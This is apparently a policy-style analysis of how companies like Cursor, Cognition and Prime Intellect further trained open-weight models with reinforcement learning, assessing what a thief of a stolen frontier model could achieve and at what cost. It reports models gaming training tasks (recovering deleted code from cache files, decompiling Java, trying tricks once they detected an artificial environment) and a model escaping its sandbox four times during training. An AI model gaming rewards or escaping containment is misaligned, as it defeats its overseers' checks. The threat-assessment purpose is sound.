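Cheap training runs on small models are weak evidence of what a well-funded team could do with a very large one. Cursor, whose code editor lets AI agents read, edit and test a customer's software, has made one of the best-documented attempts to train a very large model further. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, which it had trained only for software engineering. The model came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on some coding tests.

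Cursor did not mention at the launch that it had started from another company's model. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which runs models for others, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

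Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The checkpoint that Moonshot released with its report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), had already gone through post-training, although Cursor calls it a base model. Cursor therefore started with an assistant that already reasoned at length and used tools, much as the thief of a finished frontier model would.

### Choosing a starting model

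Cursor compared three open-weight models before it began. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the tests:

- For coding knowledge, Cursor found moments when earlier Composer models had needed to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned them into questions.
- For file tracking, a model had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The error is the average distance in characters from the true file.
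- For the loss, Cursor measured how well each model predicted the company's private code, which none of them should have seen in training.

| Model | Coding knowledge | File-tracking error | Loss on Cursor's code (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 |

DeepSeek's model had the lowest error and loss, but it scored much lower on knowledge of programming libraries. Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents, because reinforcement learning changes those abilities so much that the early scores predict little. A thief can't choose between models so freely, but could use the same kinds of test to judge whether a stolen model is worth training.

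### Continued pretraining on code

Small teams such as Tina's went straight to reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor first gave the model more training in plain text prediction, mostly on code, in three phases. The first phase used sequences of 32,000 tokens and took most of the computing. A shorter phase raised the length to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle large codebases and long sessions. The last was a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

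Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that text prediction teaches the model about libraries and common patterns in code. It doesn't teach the model to tell correct code from incorrect code, because the training text contains both, so RL has to teach that. Cassano described the continued pretraining as almost pretraining scale.

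During this stage, the loss on Cursor's private code fell by roughly the same amount each time the computing doubled. If the computing doubled ten times between the first measurement and the last, about a thousandfold increase, then a tenth of the total computing would achieve about two-thirds of the total fall. A thief on a smaller budget could therefore get much of the benefit, provided that a lower loss makes a better agent.

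Cursor tested that link on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then fine-tuned each on the same small dataset and gave each an identical RL run. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps, so RL did not erase the differences in what the models knew beforehand. But three versions of one model are a small sample, and the result may not hold between different models. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 even though another model it considered had a lower loss.

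### Practising in Cursor sessions

In the RL stage, the model worked on software projects inside sandboxes, with the same tools that agents use for Cursor's customers. A rollout might involve 50 rounds of tool use. The training software compared several rollouts of the same task, much as GRPO does, and adjusted all the model's weights instead of adding small LoRA matrices.

Cursor used each task only once, so the model had no chance to memorise a particular solution, but this required an enormous supply of tasks. Later in the run, Cursor favoured tasks on which rollouts had taken many turns or a lot of thinking.

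It also left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts at a task are correct, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 for slightly worse style, the mean is 0.995. The advantages are then +0.005 and −0.005, so the weights barely change. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.005, would turn the advantages into +1 and −1. The training would then push about as hard on a small difference in style as on whether the code is correct.

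Besides correctness, Cursor rewarded concise code, good engineering practice and clear communication, and it penalised bad habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Its researchers added rewards when new problems appeared. For example, the model at one stage began to put long chains of reasoning into code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

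To discourage wasted effort, Cursor subtracted a penalty

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the penalty is 2 for 3 units of effort, 4 for 8 units and 6 for 15. The first three units cost as much as the last seven. The model therefore has a strong reason to finish an easy task quickly, and a weaker reason to cut short a task that already needs hundreds of steps.

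A thief could copy these ideas but not the full training method, because Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal when the Sequoia interviewer asked about it.

Long tasks can also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, which Cassano put at 200,000 tokens for Composer 2. When a rollout approaches the limit, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Cursor applied the final reward to every token in the rollout, including the summaries. A summary that leaves out an important fact tends to lead to a failed task, so training makes such omissions less likely. This method produced fewer errors than asking a model to summarise with a separate prompt, and it let rollouts run to millions of tokens.

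### Why training and inference must use the same experts

RL on a large model usually involves two programs. An inference engine generates the rollouts, and the training software recalculates the probability of each token in them and adjusts the weights. Given the same weights, the two programs should get identical probabilities, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. A computer that rounds to four digits gets 1,000 from (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 1,001 from 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4).

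These errors are usually harmless, but in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model they can change which experts process a token. Kimi K2.5's router scores 384 experts for each token and sends the token to the top eight. If the eighth and ninth scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding error can reverse their order. The inference engine may then use one expert to produce a token, while the training software adjusts another that wasn't used.

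*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 2,048 mathematics problems, and the researchers ran its answers through the training software. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. In one experiment, an ordinary GRPO run collapsed after 120 steps.

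Their remedy is to record which experts the inference engine used and make the training software use the same ones. The router still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets, so it can keep learning. This halved the mismatch between the two programs, bringing it close to that of a model without experts. Cursor adopted the method, except for recorded experts that the training software scored implausibly low.

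Later work is less clear about how much this helps. In *Relax* (2026), replaying the experts reduced the mismatch by about 38%, but rewards rose in the same way with or without it. The manual-like *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that the benefit may be limited when rollouts and training run at the same time, as they did at Cursor, because the weights change during a rollout and the mismatch has other sources too. Its large example run on GLM-5.2 leaves replay off. A thief with an MoE model would have to watch for the mismatch, but could turn on replay in Miles with a simple setting.

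Training was more sensitive to other numerical details. Cursor used a four-bit number format to speed up part of the training. When it tried a fast, approximate kind of division in that format, training broke down after roughly a hundred steps.

### How much the model improved

Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 in its own software. Moonshot had also published scores for Kimi K2.5 on two of the tests. All scores are percentages.

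| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, which uses tasks from its engineers' real sessions. These tasks differ greatly from those in public tests. The typical request is only 390 characters long, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. This makes CursorBench more realistic, but Composer 2 was trained with the same tools on similar requests, so some of the gain must come from learning how Cursor works.

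On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repairs to public software projects, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points above Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5 but only 0.7 above Moonshot's, so the size of the improvement depends on which starting score is right. Terminal-Bench gives stronger evidence of a general gain, because it covers many kinds of command-line work and Composer 2 beat Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 by 11 points.

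These are large improvements for a model that its developer had already finished, but they are all in programming. Cassano said the aim was to devote the model's limited capacity to software engineering inside Cursor, and the technical report contains no tests of science, medicine or general conversation.

Cursor also looked at whether RL had taught the model anything new. The model's average score and best-of-k score (similar to pass@k) both rose steadily during RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. That may be right, but selection can also raise a best-of-k score unless k is very large. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, RL lost its advantage only at 256 attempts. Running that many long coding sessions for each problem would be very expensive.

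Cassano's account lies between the two views. He suggested that the model improves quickly in the first phase of RL because it learns to answer as an expert would, instead of imitating both the experts and the students in its training text. Further progress takes much more computing. He called this a personal theory without evidence, but it fits the early gains that small models make with little computing.

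### Composer 2.5 and harder tasks

Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint. According to Cursor, the new model scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, gains of 7.6 and 6.1 points over Composer 2. On a harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2%, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2. So further training could add considerably more to Kimi K2.5 than Composer 2 had shown.

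During training, the model began to solve most of its problems, which leaves RL with little to learn from. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company selected and created harder tasks during the run, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result.

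Some of these tasks had unintended shortcuts. The model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring agents. A thief who missed them would be training the model to look for leftover files.

Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes in a long rollout. For instance, a call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward if hundreds of other calls succeed. Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake, calculated how this changed the model's token probabilities, and trained the model to give similar probabilities without the reminder. This partly addresses the missing-teacher problem because the model with the hint serves as the teacher, but a person or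 program still has to notice the mistake and supply a useful hint.

### Estimating the computing bill

Cursor has not published the cost of either model, but it has said what share of the computing was its own. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, wrote on 20 March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's base model (Dataconomy reproduces the post). For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%.

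Moonshot's report allows a rough estimate of the base. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

If that is a quarter of the total, Cursor's share is three times as much, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100, a common Nvidia training chip, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed at 16 bits. Cursor's share would then take about 6 million H100-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour.

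This is probably too low. To turn K2 into K2.5, Moonshot trained it on roughly another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, which doubles the base. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart from Cursor in which K2 and K2.5 each account for 7.5% of Composer 2.5's computing. These equal shares match the equal token counts, so Cursor apparently counts both rounds of training.

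| Model and assumed base | Cursor's own operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, counting K2 only | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | $12 million |
| Composer 2, counting K2 and K2.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 12 million | $24 million |
| Composer 2.5, counting K2 and K2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 23 million | $45 million |

The middle row is plausible for a company of Cursor's size. Cassano said that Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs, and 10,000 H100s could supply 12 million GPU-hours in 50 days.

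The estimate could still be wrong by a factor of two or more. Cursor trained on newer chips in eight-bit and four-bit formats, so each chip did more work per hour. But RL often leaves chips idle, and the figures leave out sandboxes, salaries and possibly failed experiments. Robinson's "compute" might also mean chip time instead of the number of arithmetic operations.

A bill in the tens of millions of dollars is small for a government or a large technology company. But Cursor used about three times as much computing for Composer 2 as Moonshot had used to make Kimi K2.5, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5. Those ratios may not apply to a stolen frontier model, which would have cost much more to pretrain. Composer 2's scores rose steadily throughout RL, so someone with less money could stop early and keep part of the gain.

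### Sandboxes, software and users

Cursor also needed environments to train the model in. Its internal platform, Anyrun, gives each rollout a separate virtual computer with a full development environment. One cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of these computers and start more than 500 a second. Anyrun can save a computer's state partway through a task, so a crash doesn't waste a long rollout, and it controls all internet access.

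Some of the model's tools, such as a search engine for code, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a second copy of its production backend for training. One reason for such care, according to Cassano, was that the model could sometimes detect that it was in an artificial environment and then tried tricks that would earn a reward there but be useless to a customer.

A thief who wanted a good general coding agent could do without much of this. Cassano said Cursor bought no environments from specialist vendors, because GitHub has very many software projects and a model can install what each one needs to run. Cursor has not released the tasks it made from these projects, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

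Finding enough chips in one place would be easier than one might expect from the model's size, because only the training software has to run on a single tightly connected cluster. For Composer 2, Fireworks AI ran the rollouts on clusters in several parts of the world, including chips that served Cursor's customers at busier times. The full model takes up about a terabyte, but each training step changes it so little that a compressed update is only a few gigabytes. A thief could spread the rollouts in the same way, but would have to keep a complete copy of the stolen weights at every site.

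Staff may be harder to find. The technical report lists 54 contributors, including Niklas Muennighoff, who had led the work on s1. Cursor still had too few engineers to build its own inference system, so it paid Fireworks to run the model.

Cursor looks for signs that users were happy or unhappy with the model's work, trains on those signs and releases an updated model every few hours. A thief could hardly obtain this feedback, because collecting it requires a product with many users and a model that is already good enough for people to use.

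Cassano said that Cursor had started from an open model to get something useful to customers quickly, and hoped to pretrain its own later. Cursor soon began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the first joint release in July. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company.

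## SWE-1.7 to SWE-2.1: more reinforcement learning on finished models

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started from later and more heavily trained Kimi models than Cursor did. It trained SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7 Code, and SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 from the much larger Kimi K3. For all three, it went straight to reinforcement learning (RL), without the long continued pretraining that Cursor used.

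Moonshot had already trained both starting models hard on programming, so a thief with a finished frontier model would start from a similar position. The newsletter article *Model Drop* describes K2.7 Code as a K2 model that Moonshot had post-trained for coding. Moonshot's report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a post-training stage built around RL.

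### Gains over the starting models

The scores in the table are percentages from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026). SWE-2 Flash is a smaller model that Cognition trained from Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines.

| Test | SWE-1.7, from Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-2, from Kimi K3 | SWE-2 Flash, from Inkling-Small |
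|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 → 42.3 | 44.2 → 50.0 | 21.5 → 45.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 → 81.5 | 88.3 → 92.8 | 64.7 → 89.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5 → 77.8 | – | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | – | 68.5 → 73.0 | 17.4 → 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 21.5 → 27.3 | 0.9 → 20.0 |

Cognition's RL added fewer points to stronger starting models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this is partly because K3 had little room to improve. RL removed 38% of K3's failures there, compared with 32% of K2.7's. K3 had more room to improve on FrontierCode, but RL removed only 10% of its failures there, compared with 17% of K2.7's. FrontierCode 1.1 has 100 tasks in its main set, so SWE-2's gain on it is about six tasks. That would be weak evidence of improvement on its own, but SWE-2 also gained 4.5 to 5.8 points on each of the other tests.

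FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, meant to test whether a model's code is good as well as correct. In mekpro's Hacker News thread, *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, a commenter suggested that Cursor and Cognition each overfit to their own benchmark, because both companies draw training data and test tasks from their own users' sessions. Cognition's own model, SWE-1.7, scored lower on FrontierCode than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored only 25.6%, less than the unmodified K2.7 Code.

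An earlier Cognition project shows why the worry is reasonable. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained with RL to find bugs. The model closed all of its gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on tests that resembled its training data, but only about 40% of a much larger gap on unfamiliar tests. Terminal-Bench, which Cognition did not write, is therefore the better guide to how much SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 improved. SWE-1.7 gained 8.8 points on it, and SWE-2 gained 4.5 to 5.8.

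Cognition released SWE-1.7 on 8 July 2026, and Moonshot's K3 overtook it later that month. Before anyone outside Moonshot had trained K3 further, it scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode, and on DeepSWE it scored 68.5% to SWE-1.7's 37.7%. A thief who had spent the spring improving a copy of the older model would have fallen behind in the same way.

### Entropy collapse

RL depends on differences between a model's attempts. Entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, usually falls as training reinforces what works. If it falls too far, the model stops producing new approaches and its rewards level off. Pan and colleagues found that this problem, called entropy collapse, could stop a strong model's progress within a few hundred steps.

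They trace part of the problem to very unlikely tokens. Such a token often appears in an attempt that has already gone wrong, so the attempt fails and the training code lowers the token's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the token that was already the most likely.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The model happens to pick the third, and the attempt fails with an advantage of −1. Each token has an underlying score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. With a step size of 1, the logits change by

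+0.60, +0.39 and −0.99

The first token's logit rises more than the second's because its probability was higher. The new probabilities are about 0.65, 0.34 and 0.002, and entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.66. The model has become more confident in the first token without sampling it. A real training step is far smaller, but a long run contains a great many steps.

Cognition's remedy was top-p sampling, which restricts the model to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.98, the model in this example could pick only the first two tokens, so the accidental push would never happen. The drawback is that the model can no longer sample a good but very unlikely token. Cognition evidently lost less from this restriction than it gained from longer training.

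Numerical errors were the other main threat to long runs. Like Cursor, Cognition recorded which experts produced each token and reused them in training. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, describes how the team worked through such failures on earlier models. A run might collapse after 200 steps. The team would find the cause, fix it and start again, and the new run would follow almost the same path to step 200, then continue to 300 or more. Each fix therefore used up a large part of a training run, as it would for a thief without a working recipe.

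### Controlling the length of a rollout

RL often teaches a model to work longer. During one run for SWE-1.6, the predecessor of SWE-1.7, the model went from solving 52% of internal test tasks to 68%, while its average thinking doubled to about 8,000 tokens, according to ZenML. Some of the extra work was useless. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reasoned in loops and kept rechecking its work.

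For SWE-2, Cognition put a price on effort. A user can run the model at several effort levels, and the reward for a rollout at level e was

R = S − λₑC

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the rollout, and λₑ is the penalty at that level. Cognition set each penalty from the starting model's own trade-off between cost and success. Suppose that at medium effort one more dollar of work raises K3's success rate by 5 percentage points. Setting λ to 0.05 per dollar makes the extra success worth exactly what it costs, so the model gains nothing by simply working more or less. It can raise its reward only by solving more tasks for the same money or the same tasks for less. At high effort an extra dollar buys less success, so the penalty is lower. Moonshot had trained a separate specialist for each combination of field and effort level and then merged them, while Cognition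 trained all the levels in one run.

Length also upsets the comparison between attempts. Take a group of two, in which a success took 1,000 tokens and a failure took 9,000. The plain average reward is 0.5, so every token in the success gets an advantage of +0.5 and every token in the failure gets −0.5. The downward pushes outweigh the upward ones nine to one. If the average is weighted by length, it becomes

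(1 × 1,000 + 0 × 9,000) / 10,000 = 0.1

The advantages are then +0.9 and −0.1, and the pushes total 900 in each direction. Cognition had used a length-weighted average since SWE-1.6 and reports that it made training much more stable.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that rollout lengths still swung up and down during training and often destabilised it. The company changed its algorithms to damp the swings, but does not say how. It could then train on tasks that took from a few minutes to many hours.

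### Training in four countries

Cognition trained SWE-1.7 with chips in the United States, Canada, Malaysia and Australia. ZenML reports that it did so because it could not get one large block of chips soon enough, while smaller blocks were available in many places. As with Composer 2, only the rollouts were spread out. The cluster that adjusted the weights was in the United States, and it sent compressed updates to the other sites through ordinary cloud storage.

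A formula that Baronio and colleagues used for SWE-1.6 shows how much of the work can move elsewhere. To keep both halves of the system busy, the ratio of training chips to inference chips should be

(1 + r) × (generation speed per chip) / (training speed per chip)

where r is the number of tokens the model reads for each one it writes. If r is 3, a chip generates 1,000 tokens a second and a chip trains on 8,000 (values chosen here for easy arithmetic), the ratio is 4 × 1,000 / 8,000, or one half. Two-thirds of the chips would then generate rollouts, and those could be almost anywhere.

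This arrangement makes rollouts stale, because a long one may begin with one version of the weights and reach the training cluster several versions later. With 200 inference engines each working on 32 rollouts, 6,400 are in progress at once. If each training step uses 1,600, a rollout is about four steps out of date by the time it is used for training. Cognition's early algorithms could hardly tolerate any staleness, but its later ones could tolerate enough to keep all the inference chips busy.

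Hardware failures become common at this scale. Pan and colleagues report that failures never stalled the SWE-1.7 run. But in an October interview with Gayton (2026), *Cognition Scales AI Agent Infrastructure*, Alberti said that losing one replica can bring down a whole run and that he wanted 99.99% reliability across thousands of chips. Even so, someone working in secret could rent small blocks of chips more easily than one huge cluster.

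### What Cognition has said about computing

Cognition has not disclosed enough for a cost estimate as good as the one for Composer 2. The company started doing RL with a few interns and 32 H200 chips. By March 2026 it was training SWE-1.6 on thousands of Nvidia's GB200 chips and had about a hundred times as much computing available as for SWE-1.5. The announcements for the later models describe better throughput, more environments and, for SWE-2.1, "many days of training". They omit the figures most needed to estimate cost, such as total chip-hours and the share spent on failed runs.

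Any estimate of the cost has to start from those vague words. If training SWE-2.1 took 4,000 chips running for 30 days, it used about 2.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. K3 has about three times as many active parameters as the K2 models, so each token requires about three times as much arithmetic, although Cognition offset some of the increase by using four-bit and eight-bit number formats.

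The team was small by the standards of frontier companies. The SWE-1.7 announcement has 17 authors, compared with 54 contributors for Composer 2. Contractors helped the SWE-1.7 team with data and tools. The team checked every task automatically by running it, dropped tasks that taught the model little, and tightened those the model could pass by cheating. For SWE-2, Cognition tripled the number of environments and used earlier checkpoints of the model to find weaknesses in the verifiers. A thief with a strong model could also use it to find weaknesses in verifiers.

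### Continued pretraining for a weaker model

Unlike Cognition's other models, SWE-2 Flash went through continued pretraining (more text prediction) before RL. Its base model, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. Inkling-Small could already do simple terminal work but scored only 3.2% on FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark. After continued pretraining and RL, it scored 24.0%, level with SWE-2, a model ten times its size, but it remained well behind SWE-2 on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

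Cognition chose the text by running small trials. It trained the model on a standard mixture, then measured how many tokens each alternative mixture needed to reach the same loss on a private set of code. A mixture that reached that loss with 25 billion tokens instead of 30 billion would have an efficiency of 1.2. The final dataset held a few trillion tokens of code, scientific articles, blogs and other text. Cognition kept the scarcest and best material for the end.

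This stage may have been fairly cheap. For three trillion tokens, the arithmetic is

6 × 12 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations

At the speed and price assumed for Composer 2, that would take 150,000 H100-hours and cost $300,000, not including the RL or collecting and cleaning the text. K3 has almost nine times as many active parameters, so the same stage would cost around $2.6 million for a model of its size.

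Cognition published no scores from between the two stages, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Cognition attributes most of the improvement in its RL to better and more varied tasks. The weak starting point must also have helped, but a stolen frontier model would be much more like K3.

### Cognition and Moonshot train the same model

Both companies continued to train K3 in the autumn of 2026, which makes it possible to compare an outside team with the original developer. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Cognition released SWE-2.1 in November. These are Cognition's measurements:

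| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| SWE Marathon 1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 73.1 |

Cognition's model scores clearly higher than Moonshot's on three of the five tests, about the same on SWE-Atlas QA and ten points lower on Terminal-Bench. Its biggest lead is on Cognition's own benchmark, where it scores more than twice as high. It also leads by 12 points on ProgramBench and 16 on SWE Marathon, so it is hard to attribute the whole result to Cognition's use of its own benchmark, although Cognition also ran the comparison.

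Moonshot aimed to improve a wider range of abilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot used substantially more RL than it had for K3, spread across hundreds of kinds of task. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the resulting model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of general ability. Cognition published no comparable results for SWE-2.1 outside programming and security. Its results suggest that an outsider can match or beat the developer in a field it concentrates on, but they are little evidence of whether Cognition could have made K3 better at everything.

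The two teams may also have started from slightly different checkpoints. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement, says that Moonshot also changed the data for continued pretraining, so K3.1 Pro is probably more than the finished K3 with extra RL. An outsider who has only the checkpoint in the file can't go back to an earlier one and repeat a training stage, as the developer can.

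Security is the one field where Moonshot deliberately held back. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on attacks before releasing the weights. SWE-2.1 improved a great deal on a range of security tests. Cognition presents this partly as a by-product of training for general ability and long tasks, but the training also included security tasks.

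The same skills made the training riskier. Cognition's staff looked for holes in the sandboxes beforehand. They also added a standing test in which the model tries to escape, with an alarm if it succeeds. The model found new weaknesses four times during training. A thief who trained a stronger model with less care might not notice an escape, and a model loose on the internet could also expose the operation.

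### Whether post-training has a ceiling

Pan and colleagues argued in July that their gains on K2.7 challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling", a point after which more RL on a finished model achieves little. The best evidence for their view came later, from K3. In September, SWE-2's gains of less than six points on each test could reasonably have suggested that K3 had little room left to improve. Eleven weeks later, Cognition had trained the same starting model to twice SWE-2's score on Terminal-Bench, and Moonshot had gone further still. Cognition's tasks and algorithms in September, rather than K3 itself, had limited SWE-2's gains.

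Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it kept RL runs going for thousands of steps when it trained MAI-Thinking-1. This supports the same conclusion but is less relevant to theft, because that model began RL without having seen any reasoning traces and so had far more to learn than a finished one.

None of this shows that Cognition taught K3 abilities it lacked. Long tasks magnify small gains in reliability. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. If training halves the error rate to 0.5%, the model completes the task 61% of the time, even though it could already do every step. Pass@k scores for the original K3 would help to separate greater reliability from new skill, but Cognition has not reported them. The distinction matters less to a thief here than for short mathematics problems, because a dependable agent can finish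 work that an erratic one cannot, and rerunning a task of several hours until it succeeds is slow and expensive.

A harder objection is that K3 started out behind the leading closed models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledged at K3's release that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and SWE-2.1 is still behind Claude Opus 5.5 on all five tests in Cognition's comparison. Some of what Cognition added may be training that the leading closed models had already received. If so, a thief who took one of those models would gain less from the same tasks and would need harder ones.

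## INTELLECT-3 and the supply of training tasks and verifiers

To keep improving a finished model with reinforcement learning (RL), a trainer needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, each with a reliable verifier. Cursor has not released its tasks. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing and training tools, released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. It trained the model using only public tasks, and INTELLECT-3 beat the original developer's version on all six reported tests. A much stronger stolen model would probably solve most of those public tasks already, so its holder would have to find, buy or make harder ones.

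### Training an open model on public tasks

In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. Z.ai had post-trained the same base into its own assistant, GLM-4.5-Air, so the two finished models can be compared directly.

The team first fine-tuned the base on about 217 billion tokens of public examples, largely solutions written by DeepSeek R1. A smaller second stage taught it to use tools and work through long tasks. RL then covered six kinds of task:

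| Kind of task | Number | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | A script compares answers, and a grading model rechecks those marked wrong |
| Programming puzzles | 8,600 | Up to 15 tests per problem |
| Science | 29,300 | A script and a grading model |
| Logic puzzles and games | 11,600 | Programs from an earlier public project |
| Web research | 2,200 | Comparison with a known answer |
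| Repairs to GitHub projects | over 20,000 prepared projects | The project's own tests |

The work used 512 H200 chips for two months, including trial runs. If the chips were busy throughout, that is about 737,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Senghaas and colleagues tested all the models under the same settings. Scores are percentages, and "DeepSeek R1" refers to the version that wrote the example solutions.

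| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

INTELLECT-3 leads Z.ai's version by six to eight points on four tests and by about one point on the two hardest science and expert tests. It beats its teacher, R1, on four of the six tests, and its scores rose during RL, so imitating R1 probably doesn't explain the whole result. The table doesn't include tests of software repair or web research, although the team trained the model on both.

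Public tasks were therefore good enough to match a developer's post-training of a model this size. But INTELLECT-3 started from a base model, so much of the $1.5 million paid for work that a thief with a finished assistant could skip. Rewards were still rising when the run ended. In 2026 Prime Intellect released *INTELLECT-3.1*, which it made by giving INTELLECT-3 more RL on mathematics, programming and tool use.

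### Why very easy and very hard tasks waste computing

INTELLECT-3's training compared attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, in groups of 16. The advantages depend on how many of the 16 are correct:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

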